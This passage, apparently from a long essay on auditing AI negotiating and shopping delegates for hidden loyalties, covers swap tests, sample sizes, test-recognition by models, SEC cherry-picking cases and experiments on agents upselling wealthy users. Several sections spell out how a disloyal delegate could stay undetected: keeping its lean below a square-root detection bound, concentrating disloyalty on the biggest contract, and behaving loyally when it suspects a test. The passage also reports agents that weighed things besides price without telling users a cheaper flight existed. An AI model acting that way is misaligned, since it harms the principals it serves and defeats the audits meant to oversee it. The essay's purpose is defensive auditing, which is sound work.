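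The closest existing experiment tests whether agents favor certain websites. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language-model agents pairs of search results that met the same requirements, one from a site the agent tended to prefer and one from a site it tended to avoid. They then swapped the site labels without changing the titles or descriptions, and showed each pair in both orders. In shopping, the agents chose items under the preferred label between 19 and 65 percentage points more often than items under the other. For hotels and other accommodation, the difference was between 3 and 24 points.

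No site had paid these agents, so the experiment measured their default preferences for certain names. Such preferences can distort an audit. If the tester swaps the vendors' names along with the margins, a delegate that trusts one name more will seem to choose by margin. The tester therefore needs to swap names and margins separately.

Missing information can also give a name more influence. When a product description omitted the price, Song and colleagues saw agents justify their choice by saying that the preferred site was usually cheap. Adding the same acceptable price to both products reduced the preference for that site by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested this way. Auditors running a swap test should therefore specify every term of both deals.

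### Changes that have nothing to do with loyalty

A model may change its answer just because the text changed, whatever the change means. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave a model 919 medical questions. When they changed the patient's gender, the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed 14.1%. Someone who saw only the first number might have concluded that the model was biased by gender.

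Rerunning the same prompt shows how much a model's output varies when nothing has changed, and *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments, includes such a check on 500 cases. But this check isn't enough, because rewording a prompt can also change the output. In an experiment on medical advice, Yang and colleagues made 24 comparisons and found 14 in which an edit had more effect than rerunning the prompt. When they instead compared the edits with rewordings of similar length, 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant.

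In a swap test, random variation in the delegate's choices goes in both directions and mostly cancels out, so it makes a lean harder to find but doesn't create one. A consistent reaction to the text is a more serious risk, because the delegate might favor whichever deal is next to the larger number. The tester can check this by labeling 14 and 22 as meaningless reference codes instead of margins. If the delegate still favors the deal marked 22, its choice isn't evidence of loyalty to the vendor. The tester can also assign the gain to an unrelated company in some trials. A delegate that favors that company just as much has no special loyalty to its developer.

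The order of the deals also matters. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language models compared pairs of chatbot answers that contained advertising. Their verdicts were inconsistent in 31.4% of cases on average when the researchers swapped the two answers. The tester should therefore randomize the order of B and C independently of the margins.

Even if the delegate's choice clearly follows the vendor's margin, the firm may not have lost anything, because B and C are worth the same to it on average if every weight in the range is equally likely. A delegate that breaks this near-tie in the vendor's favor may be polite rather than disloyal. The tester can lower both of C's scores by two points, then by four, and so on, while keeping C's margin higher. The point at which the delegate stops choosing C shows how much of the firm's utility it will give up for eight units of vendor margin.

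A lean also doesn't show that anybody intended it. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the better product. In 80% of the pairs, the better product carried the name of one made-up shop. After training, the models chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. A developer could unknowingly create a lean toward a business partner in the same way if the partner's offers happened to be the better ones in the training data.

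### How many decisions an audit needs

The number of decisions depends on the size of the lean and on the errors the auditor will tolerate. The usual convention accepts a 5% chance of accusing a loyal delegate and requires an 80% chance of catching a disloyal one. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the US standards institute's handbook of statistics, gives the formula. For a two-way tie-break with a loyal share of 50%, it becomes

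n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where p is the share of decisions in which the delegate picks the better-paying deal. The 1.96 comes from the 5% error rate, counted in both directions, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Share of better-paying deals picked | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

NIST also gives a correction that adds 10 decisions to the figure for 60% and 20 to the figure for 55%. Six decisions are enough to detect a delegate that always takes the better-paying deal, since a loyal delegate would choose the same side six times in a row only about 3% of the time.

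These figures assume that the auditor knows which deal pays more. If the auditor has only rough estimates of the margins and ranks the deals wrongly in one case out of five, a delegate that picks the better-paying deal 60% of the time will appear to pick it 56% of the time. Detecting this preference then takes about 540 decisions instead of 194.

They also assume that the delegate's decisions are independent. In a swap test, the coin tosses control the rate of false accusations even when decisions are related, but 194 repeats of one scenario still show only how the delegate behaves in that scenario. An ordinary record of past deals has no such randomization. If the delegate makes a single guess about the firm's priorities and applies it to 194 contracts, the auditor has closer to one observation than to 194.

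*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) points out that tests of this kind are valid only at a sample size set in advance. An auditor who tests the data so far at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of accusing a loyal delegate.

Betting offers a way around this. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before each swapped decision, stakes a fifth of the current capital at even odds on the better-paying deal. Against a loyal delegate the bet is fair, so the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check after every decision and stop as soon as the capital reaches 20. If the delegate picks the better-paying deal 60% of the time, this takes about 150 decisions on average. A fixed-size test needs 153 if, like the bet, it can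 detect a lean in only one direction. A stake that suits a lean of this size will do worse against a smaller one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this family of tests to audits of AI systems.

### When the choice doesn't move

Suppose the delegate picks the better-paying deal in 97 of 194 swapped decisions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 57%, so the result is compatible with a lean of up to seven points. The auditor has learned that a large lean is unlikely for this beneficiary, in this kind of choice and with a gain of this size. The delegate might still lean toward somebody else, lean only when more money is at stake, or do all its favors before the final choice.

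A strong preference for one deal can also make a bias toward higher margins harder to detect. Suppose a higher margin multiplies the odds of choosing a deal by 1.5. If the delegate would otherwise choose evenly, it now picks the higher-margin deal 60% of the time. If it would otherwise pick C 95% of the time, it now picks C 96.6% of the time when C has the higher margin and 92.7% when B does. If each has the higher margin equally often, the delegate picks the higher-margin deal only 52% of the time, and the tester needs about 5,100 decisions instead of the 194 needed in the even case. A sensible tester therefore adjusts the terms of the deals until the delegate splits its choices roughly evenly, and only then introduces the margins.

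Another remedy is to measure the model's probabilities instead of its choices, if the developer makes the probabilities available. Yang and colleagues asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the gender flipped only 0.7% more answers than rewording did, but the probabilities shifted clearly toward "nurse" for women. They also warn that a null result means only that the effect is indistinguishable from that of the comparison, so there may still be an effect.

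### What a careful beneficiary can still take

For small leans, the square root in the formula is close to 0.5. The top of the fraction is then about 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84) = 1.4, and solving for the lean gives

detectable lean ≈ 1.4 / √n.

If the two deals differ by G in what they pay the beneficiary, a lean of this size brings it an extra 1.4 × G / √n per decision. Over n decisions, the total is

n × 1.4 × G / √n = 1.4 × G × √n.

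For B and C, where G is 8, this gives the following amounts.

| Decisions | Detectable lean, in percentage points | Extra margin per deal | Total extra margin | Total if the delegate always picks the better-paying deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 | 1.12 | 112 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 0.35 | 354 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.11 | 1,120 | 40,000 |

With a hundred times as many deals, the beneficiary can take ten times as much in total undetected, but only a tenth as much per deal. This is because a loyal delegate's choices also vary by chance, and the total variation grows with the square root of the number of deals, n. Similarly, in information theory, Wang (2016) proves in *Optimal Throughput for Covert Communication Over a Classical-Quantum Channel* that the amount of information a sender can transmit unnoticed over n uses of a noisy channel grows like √n.

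"Detectable" here means an 80% chance of detection, which few beneficiaries would consider safe. Halving the lean halves the total it brings in and lowers the chance of detection to 29%. To stay hidden, a delegate must also keep reducing its lean as the record grows. An auditor with 19,600 decisions will probably detect a constant lean of one point.

Economists have found a similar effect when agents report their own preferences. Jackson and Sonnenschein's 2007 paper *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* links many independent copies of a decision and requires the frequency of each agent's claims to match the known distribution of preferences. The loss caused by the agents' self-interest then becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel's 2022 *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* corrects a bound in that paper and confirms that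 the fraction of lies approaches zero. A firm whose needs vary from contract to contract could use this idea by letting its delegate claim that service matters most in no more than 30% of cases. But a disloyal delegate isn't reporting its own preferences, and it could save those claims for the vendors that profit most from D.

The square-root limit also assumes that the stakes are similar. Suppose the two deals differ by 8 units of margin on each of 99 contracts and by 800 on one more. A delegate that is disloyal only on the large contract leaves a single suspicious choice, which a loyal delegate would have made half the time. Giving that contract more weight in the test doesn't help, because its chance variation grows by the same factor. No statistical test of this record can reliably detect disloyalty on the firm's biggest contract, so someone has to review it individually.

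### Testing many possible beneficiaries

An auditor often doesn't know whom the delegate might favor. Testing 20 suspects at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the delegate is loyal and the tests are independent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests uses a 0.25% level instead of 5%. When Yang and colleagues applied this correction within groups of 12 tests, only 5 of their 120 comparisons against rewording remained significant.

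Correcting for the number of suspects requires fairly few extra decisions. Detecting a 60% share takes 194 decisions for one suspect, 371 for each of 20 suspects and 596 for each of 1,000. The tester may not need separate decisions for each suspect, because a single decision can include randomized gains for several of them, such as a margin for the vendor and a commission for the developer.

In a record of real deals, the bigger obstacle is that each vendor appears rarely. If 10,000 two-way decisions involve 500 vendors equally, the auditor has only 20 decisions for each vendor. Even if 50% is the right standard, the delegate has to choose the deal a vendor prefers 15 times out of 20 for the result to be significant, or 19 times after correcting for testing 500 vendors.

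For their long list of websites, Song and colleagues used a less strict method that controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites, at 5%. This suits a first screening, after which the auditor can run a new swap test on each flagged vendor. Some prior suspicion helps in any case. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors detected hidden loyalties more often once they knew whom a model favored, though detection remained low.

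### Whether the delegate chooses the same way in use

A swap test uses invented negotiations, and a delegate that recognizes them as invented could choose loyally until the test is over. Models are good at recognizing tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, after some adjustments to the scores. The newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors.

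This measures an ability, but it doesn't show that models think about tests without prompting, or that a delegate would break ties differently if it suspected a test. Nor can an auditor rely on the delegate to mention such a suspicion. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often a model says it is being tested during tests and during real use, cautions that a model's silence isn't evidence that it is unaware.

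More realistic tests can be harder for a model to recognize as tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations as tests but only 5.4% of real conversations, and its rate for the replays was much closer to the rate for real conversations. The replays also predicted how often models would misbehave after release, usually to within a factor of two to five. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the replay conditions differed from those in real use.

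Negotiations should suit this method, because the tie-break is a single step. An auditor could take a real negotiation up to the point where the vendor has accepted both B and C, insert one of the two versions of the margins, and let the delegate choose. The margins might look odd, since vendors rarely reveal them. If the delegate also searches files or sends emails, the replay has to imitate the results. Williams and colleagues did this for coding agents by having another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones then did no better than chance.

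The most direct evidence would come from real decisions. If the delegate sees the developer's commission next to each offer, the firm can hide that figure in a random half of its decisions and compare the choices. Song and colleagues did something similar with real search results. When they restored the hidden addresses and site names, the scores of preferred sites rose by about 6 points and those of avoided sites fell by about as much. This kind of comparison needs about 390 decisions in each half to detect a shift from 50% to 60%. A firm that signs twenty contracts a year would need almost forty years, so the method is realistic mainly for someone who can pool many users' decisions.

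## Comparing what one delegate does for different principals

Forty firms that each sign twenty contracts a year through the same delegate produce 800 decisions a year between them, enough for a comparison that would take one firm almost forty years. Pooling records also makes it possible to distinguish a loyal delegate that always guesses a weight of 0.4 from one that favors a vendor who earns most on D. A single firm can't tell them apart, however long its record, because both sign D every time for that firm.

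The records differ when the firms buy from different vendors. Suppose many firms have each said that the weight on price is between 0.3 and 0.7, and each needs one contract from the usual five deals. Half buy from a vendor that earns most on D. The rest buy from a vendor that finds service expensive to provide and earns most on A.

| Delegate | Firms whose vendor earns most on D | Firms whose vendor earns most on A |
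|---|---|---|
| Loyal, always guesses a weight of 0.4 | Signs D | Signs D |
| Loyal, guesses evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 | Signs D for 30%, A for 19% | Signs D for 30%, A for 19% |
| Favors the vendor | Signs D | Signs A |

Each firm sees only its own contract and has no grounds for complaint, because D suits a firm that cares mostly about service and A suits one that cares mostly about price. But the firms all told the delegate the same thing, so unless it knew something else about them, it had no reason to think that half cared mostly about service and the other half mostly about price.

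When a single firm held two such contracts, it was worse off on both price and service. We can't conclude the same when the contracts belong to different firms, because one firm's savings don't compensate another. The evidence against the delegate is its inconsistency, and nobody can calculate a loss from that without knowing what the firms really want.

A weaker lean takes more firms to detect. If the delegate signs D for 60% of the firms whose vendor earns most from D and for 40% of the others, an auditor needs about 97 firms in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody appears to have made this comparison for negotiating delegates. The nearest evidence comes from human investment advisers and an experiment on shopping agents.

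### Advisers who decided later which client got which trade

An investment adviser with many clients often buys for all of them through one master account and tells the broker afterward which client gets which trade. This can be proper, since a large order may get a better price than several small ones. But an adviser who waits until prices have moved can give the winning trades to favored accounts and the losing ones to everybody else, a practice called cherry-picking. A single allocation rarely proves cherry-picking, because the same trade could have suited several clients.

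The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, looks for the pattern in bulk data from custodians, the firms that hold the clients' accounts. When the SEC (2015) announced the first case from this program, an official said the program targets allocations that even the most observant client would miss.

That case concerned Mark Welhouse, who ran a small advisory firm in Wisconsin with about 72 accounts and $4.8 million under management. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Welhouse & Associates, Inc., and Mark P. Welhouse* (2015), he bought options on an S&P 500 index fund and assigned them later in the day to himself or his clients. He made about 58% of the trades before 11 a.m. and about 58% of the allocations after 2 p.m. These claims and the figures below are allegations.

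| | Welhouse's accounts | Clients' accounts | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades | 496 | 1,127 | 1,623 |
| Money invested | $7.25 million | $8.46 million | $15.71 million |
| First-day profit | $455,277 | −$427,190 | $28,087 |
| First-day return | 6.28% | −5.05% | 0.18% |
| First-day return on options sold the same day | 9.98% | 3.56% | 7.34% |
| First-day return on options held longer | −6.49% | −12.45% | −10.88% |

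The SEC's economists counted only the return on the day of purchase, because Welhouse could use hindsight only until he allocated the trade. If every account had earned the overall average of 0.18%, his own accounts would have made about $13,000. They made $442,319 more than that, which is the SEC's estimate of what he took. The economists then ran a million random simulations to test whether luck could explain his profit, and none produced one as large. They also compared the share of profitable trades in the two groups of accounts, and put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than one in a trillion.

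Chance is a reasonable standard here, although an even split was the wrong standard for choices among deals. A loyal adviser may prefer certain trades, just as a delegate may prefer service, but he can't choose trades based on whether they will go up after he buys them. As long as both groups of accounts buy similar options, the day's price movement provides the randomness that a coin toss provides in a swap test.

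Welhouse's clients could not have discovered the cherry-picking on their own. SEC staff interviewed three who had lost money, and none knew that their accounts held these options. They checked only the total value on their statements. Reading the statements line by line would have revealed the options but not the cherry-picking, because the better trades appeared on someone else's statement. When one client asked about the losses, Welhouse said he had suffered the same losses. The broker, however, saw both sets of trades. Its surveillance system flagged his account nine times between May 2011 and September 2012, and the broker ended the relationship in December 2012.

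The SEC (2019) settled a similar case with Financial Sherpa, a California adviser that managed $6.7 million for 13 people. James Beyersdorf, who ran the firm, bought options in the morning and allocated them later in the day. Over about six months, the options he gave himself and his wife gained more than 45% in one day on average, while the options he gave clients lost 45%. The SEC put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a million. Without admitting or denying the findings, Beyersdorf and his firm agreed to pay about $436,000 in repaid profits, interest and penalties, and he accepted a permanent ban from the industry.

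### The case against Kenneth Leech

A much larger case involves Western Asset Management, which manages bonds for pension funds, mutual funds and other large clients. Kenneth Leech was its chief investment officer for most of the period from 1998 to 2024. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that between January 2021 and October 2023 he placed trades through shared accounts and typically decided hours later which portfolios would get them. Trades that gained on the first day went disproportionately to Macro Opportunities, a strategy he had founded, while those that lost went disproportionately to two larger strategies, Core and Core Plus. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports in *Former Chief Investment Officer Pleads Guilty* that Macro Opportunities received net first-day gains of at least about $600 million, and that Core and Core Plus received net first-day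 losses of at least about the same amount. The SEC again calculated a probability of less than one in a trillion that the pattern was random.

The strategies held similar kinds of assets, so a trade that suited one often suited the others. Leech therefore had something like an admissible set of clients for each trade. According to the SEC, he had a reason to favor some of them, because a dollar in Macro Opportunities could bring the firm about four times as much revenue as a dollar in Core or Core Plus, and his bonus depended on the firm's profits. In March 2023 he also moved millions of dollars of his own deferred pay into the favored portfolios.

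In November 2024, prosecutors charged Leech with four counts of fraud and one of making false statements to the SEC. Western Asset settled on June 5, 2026. Stempel (2026) reported in *Former star US bond manager Kenneth Leech pleads guilty* that the firm agreed to pay $100 million over its failure to supervise him properly, without admitting wrongdoing. According to NYU Law's *Western Asset Management Company, LLC*, the SEC also censured the firm, and the money is to go to investors in the disfavored portfolios.

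Leech's criminal case ended a week later, after jury selection had begun. He pleaded guilty to one count of obstructing an SEC proceeding, and prosecutors agreed to drop all the cherry-picking fraud charges, as his lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb (2026) point out. The plea concerned his sworn testimony in March 2024, in which he said he had an allocation in mind when he placed his trades.

On October 6, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked a court to approve a judgment that would settle its own case against Leech. He agreed to a $3 million penalty and a ban on serving as an officer or director, again without admitting the allegations. The judge in the criminal case had planned to sentence him on September 21, but on October 6 the SEC still expected the sentencing "in the coming weeks." *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million* (Kelly, 2026) reported a day later that he could face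 six to 12 months in prison.

### What one in a trillion proves

No jury weighed the statistics against Leech. According to Morningstar's *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade*, prosecutors planned to rely on the overall pattern, which professors of finance and statistics would explain, rather than on particular fraudulent trades. The defense replied that the government had no witness or document showing how the alleged scheme worked. Morningstar, which had doubted the alleged financial motive from the start, thought prosecutors might have struggled to convince a jury. Prosecutors had also wanted to present testimony that Leech's fellow traders once played a game of reconstructing his allocations, but the judge excluded it in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Leech Gets Wamco Trader ‘Parlor Game’ Excluded From Fraud Trial* (2026).

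The SEC's figure is the probability that random allocation would produce such a pattern, not the probability that a legitimate, nonrandom rule would. Suppose one strategy mostly sells Treasury futures, a position that gains when bond prices fall, and another mostly buys them, as their clients expect. In a year of falling bond prices, most first-day gains will go to the first strategy. A test against random allocation could then rule out chance just as firmly, even though nobody cherry-picked trades. The SEC claims that the strategies in Leech's case were similar, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it. A fairer test would compare only trades of the same kind on the same day.

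Leech's conviction depends on what he said about how he made his decisions, which is easier to check. An auditor can likewise ask an AI delegate how it chooses and compare the answer with its logs. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence against a language model than against Leech, though, because a model's explanation can be incomplete without any intent to deceive, as the journalist's shopping test suggested.

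In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Counterarguments to SEC Statistical Analysis in Enforcement Actions and Inquiries*, the economist Tiago Duarte-Silva and the lawyer Nicolas Morgan object to the SEC's method, with the Welhouse case as their main example. They argue that ruling out chance doesn't establish intent, and that an unusual result should start an investigation instead of settling it. They also list ways in which an honest adviser's record could look bad:

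- The adviser may buy aggressive options for himself and conservative ones for his clients.
- The clients' options may be hedges, so that a loss on them offsets a gain elsewhere in the portfolio.
- A few months or a few extreme trades may account for the whole difference.
- Returns on these options can swing by about 20 percentage points in a day, which makes a difference of 11 points between accounts look less striking.
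- A regulator that tests enough advisers will find some unusual records by luck.

The point about daily swings is weak because it applies to single trades, and the SEC compared averages over hundreds. If a single trade has a standard deviation of 20 points and the trades are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so 11 points is ten times what chance would typically produce. Options bought on the same day tend to move together, which makes the evidence weaker than the number of trades suggests. But even if the trades were equivalent to only a tenth as many independent ones, the difference would still be more than three standard errors. The possibility that one of many honest advisers got this result by luck doesn't explain much either. If the SEC tested 10,000 honest advisers, the chance that even one would produce a one-in-a-million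 result is about 1%.

A more serious possibility is that Welhouse used different strategies for his own accounts and his clients'. The SEC's figures partly address this, since his accounts did about six points better than his clients' both on options he sold the same day and on options he held longer. But the figures don't separate bets on a rising market from bets on a falling one, or risky options from safer ones. An auditor of AI delegates faces the same difficulty, because principals who get different deals may also want different things.

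### The same request from 32 different people

Researchers can remove that difficulty by inventing the principals. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) created 32 fictional users and had AI agents shop for them. Each user had one of two levels on each of five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighborhood. The users cover every combination and are all called Alex, so each wealthy user has a poor counterpart who is otherwise identical.

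In each trial, an agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programs in computer science. Wealthy and poor users sent identical requests, such as "Find me a flight," with a neutral remark about wanting to compare what was available or having to decide soon. Nobody told the agents to consider wealth, but they could look up the user's profile or, in other versions, read the user's emails. The researchers ran about 325,000 trials on 13 models.

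The table shows how much more expensive the recommendations were for wealthy users, averaged over all types of request, when the agents could look up the whole profile. A dash means fewer than half of the model's trials were valid, because it recommended options that weren't on the list or gave impossible prices.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programs, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
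| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $141 | $158 | $2,322 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5-mini | $74 | $124 | $2,647 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $112 | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
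| Qwen3.5-9B | $138 | $195 | $2,872 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $17 | −$2,056 |

The researchers compared each wealthy user with the matching poor one, which gave 16 price differences for each model and type of purchase. If wealth didn't matter, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they tested the actual average against the averages from all 65,536 ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the 16 differences. After a correction for multiple tests, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every type of purchase with enough valid trials.

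More capable models still showed the effect. Within the GPT-5 family, the gap for flights grew with model size, from $13 to $74 to $107. The two smallest gaps were Qwen3.5-2B's, because it looked up the user's finances in only 30% of trials, and GPT-5-nano's, because it found the information but hardly used it.

The agents could also infer a user's wealth from emails. Each user's inbox held ten messages, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users. One message about a tax filing mentioned capital gains of $847,000 in the rich user's version and wages of $31,400 in the poor user's. When the agents saw only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap between rich and poor users. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it had the full inbox. The researchers suspect that models limited to a few emails choose the financial ones,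 while the other messages in a full inbox weaken their effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, it read both financial ones in 97% of trials.

Hiding the financial part of the profile shrank the gap for flights to between −$11 and $17 for all 13 models. Hiding another attribute instead left most of the gap in place and sometimes widened it. When the agents couldn't see employment, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues warn that other details can stand in for wealth, but the user's job and neighborhood barely did so here, since hiding finances nearly eliminated the gap while the agents could still see both.

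### When users asked for the cheapest flight

Some users asked for the cheapest flight, which told the agent to put price before comfort, so a loyal agent should recommend the same cheap flights to all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead recommended flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($20). The models seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price, and they usually didn't tell the user that a cheaper flight was available. Replacing "cheapest" with a numerical limit, "Under $200," brought the gap close to zero for most capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

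A dominance test catches each of these failures without comparing users. For a user who wants only a low price, a $91 flight dominates a $336 one. A request to find a flight that doesn't mention price is closer to the case of the five deals. A wealthy traveler may well prefer business class, so an expensive recommendation is in the admissible set, and only comparing it with the recommendation given to the matching poor user shows that wealth influenced it.

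Priyanshu and colleagues say that this gap on its own has no clear implication for users' welfare. Wealthy people may prefer a more comfortable flight, and poor people may want one they can afford. The researchers measured what the agents recommended, not how much users benefited, and fictional users have no preferences beyond their descriptions. A loyal delegate that judges its principals' circumstances well should often produce some gap. In the five-deal example, it would sign D for a firm it correctly believes has plenty of cash but too few skilled staff, and a cheaper deal for a firm struggling to pay its bills.

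Compared with the recommendations agents made without any personal information, recommended flights were $85 more expensive for wealthy users and $51 cheaper for poor ones. Recommended insurance was $172 a month more expensive for wealthy users and $14 a month cheaper for poor ones. The researchers interpret this imbalance as upselling to people who seem to have money. It could also arise because the agents recommend fairly cheap options when they know nothing about the user, which leaves little room to go lower for poor users. The imbalance was even larger when the researchers ranked the options by price, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a recommendation already near the bottom of the list can't move down much.

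More importantly for loyalty, the experiment included no sponsor who earned more when users paid more. The gap is therefore better evidence of a default assumption that people with money want expensive things than of favoritism. A swap test could distinguish the two by randomly attaching a commission to either the cheaper or the more expensive options.

### Real principals want different things

Real principals don't come in matched pairs. Suppose two groups of firms both say that their weight on price is between 0.3 and 0.7, but their files contain more information. Firms in the first group depend on their machines and have true weights spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5. Firms in the second have spare machines and true weights between 0.5 and 0.7. A loyal delegate that reads the files correctly signs D for 60% of the first group and C for the rest, and never signs either for the second group.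 The original vendor, with margins of 10 to 40, would earn about 33 per contract from the first group and 12.5 from the second. An auditor who matched the firms only by what they had said would see the vendor making most of its profit from one group and might suspect that the delegate was favoring the vendor.

More detailed matching reduces this problem but requires more detailed records, which raise privacy questions. A firm's priorities, limits and rejected offers would all be useful to its next counterparty. Priyanshu and colleagues argue that an agent breaches privacy norms when it uses an email about someone's retirement savings to choose a flight, even if the person benefits. An audit would also use a firm's negotiation records for a new purpose.

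An auditor could compare firms whose vendors earn most on D with firms whose vendors earn most on A by asking each firm only which kind of vendor it had and which deal the delegate signed. But the auditor then couldn't tell whether the two groups of firms wanted different things.

The company that runs the delegate is most likely to hold the pooled records, but it may also be the suspected beneficiary. The SEC avoided the equivalent problem by getting records from custodians, which saw every client's trades and usually had no stake in the allocation. AI delegates may have no such third party unless their deals pass through a marketplace or payment service that records offers as well as purchases.

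### A bias toward the same deal for everyone

Comparing principals can reveal only differences in how the delegate treats them. If a developer earns a commission on D in every negotiation and its delegate signs D for every firm, the auditor will find no difference. Adding more firms doesn't help, because the same bias is in every firm's result and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from another.

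The comparison used in the trade-allocation cases would also miss a bias that hurt every account equally. The SEC measured Welhouse's gain against the average first-day return of 0.18% for all accounts together. If an adviser instead paid too much for every trade in return for favors from a broker, the average would be too low, but no account would stand out. Similarly, a broker who sold every client a bond that paid 9.00% instead of an otherwise identical one that paid 11.25% would look even-handed in a comparison of clients. Egan could detect that bias because he knew about the better bond.

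When no deal is plainly better than the others, the auditor needs a standard from outside the delegate's own record. One such standard is the behavior of another developer's delegate when the auditor gives both delegates the same offers and the same statements from the principal. If one signs deal D 80% of the time and the other 30%, at least one of them has a strong tendency that its own record would not have revealed.

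The difference doesn't show which of them is loyal, or whether either is disloyal. In Liang and Xu's tests, models from different developers divided the gains differently, although nobody had given them a reason to favor buyers or sellers. If the tester treated the most common choice among developers as the loyal one, a delegate with an unusual but harmless tendency would look less loyal than one that shared the other models' bias.

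The comparison is more informative when incentives change. Suppose one developer starts to earn a commission on D and another does not, and a tester has run the same negotiations through both developers' delegates before and after the change.

| Share of negotiations in which the delegate signs D | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer now earns a commission on D | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
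| Its developer earns no commission | 50% | 52% | +2 points |

The figures are invented. The comparison removes each delegate's fixed taste, which is present both before and after the commission, and anything that affected both delegates equally. This leaves a 13-point shift that coincides with the commission. Shopify's program for paying developers could provide a real case if some developers join before others. The result would still be ambiguous if a developer released a new model when it joined, since the new model might have different tastes.

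Comparison between developers also fails when all their delegates share a bias. In the experiment with the 32 users, models from different companies adjusted their recommendations in much the same way. The pattern of which users got more expensive recommendations correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 between the GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, and at 0.85 to 0.87 between the Claude models and GPT-5.5. These correlations concern differences between users, not a bias toward one option for everyone, but they suggest that models from separate companies can acquire similar habits. The models may also come to share an interest, for example if every developer joins the same commission program, which would leave no unpaid delegate for comparison.

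A tester can check for a shared bias by asking some principals to choose for themselves. A sample of firms would see all five deals, carefully weigh price and service, and pick one without a delegate's advice. If 30% of them choose D while every developer's delegate signs it for 70% of similar firms, the delegates share a bias toward D, whatever its cause. The firms in the sample would have to do the work a delegate was meant to save them, but a few dozen firms would be enough to reveal a difference that large.

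## Fixing the choice rule in advance and removing the conflict of interest

Comparing principals requires dozens of firms, and a statistical audit can require hundreds of decisions. A firm that signs a single maintenance contract has neither, but it can still check that one choice if the delegate has to write down a rule for choosing before seeing any offers. The firm can then work out which deal the rule selects and compare it with the deal the delegate signed.

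The record should contain what the firm has said about its priorities, the test for which deals are admissible and the rule for choosing among them. Suppose the delegate commits to signing the deal with the smallest maximum regret. If the vendor offers all five deals and the delegate signs D, it has broken the rule, because C has the smallest maximum regret. The delegate can no longer explain that it thought the firm cared more about service. The breach might still be an honest mistake, but the firm doesn't need to know the reason to object. (A similar record would have settled whether Kenneth Leech had an allocation in mind when he placed his trades.)

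The record should also fix how the delegate turns an offer into scores, because a delegate that can score offers freely could still steer the result. For example, if it scores B's service as 59 instead of 55, B's maximum regret falls from 11.1 to 8.3 and the rule selects B instead of C. A language model may have to read the offers, but a short program can apply a fixed scoring formula and make the choice.

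### Four rules and what each costs

The table shows four kinds of rule applied to the five deals, with three versions of the second kind. The average loss is how much less the signed deal is worth to the firm than its best deal, averaged over weights on price from 0.3 to 0.7, all treated as equally likely.

| Rule | Deal signed | Average loss | Largest possible loss | Counterparty's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
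| Smallest maximum regret | C | 2.5 | 9.0 | 22 |
| Fixed order: price first | A | 7.5 | 24.1 | 10 |
| Fixed order: service first | D | 6.0 | 21.1 | 40 |
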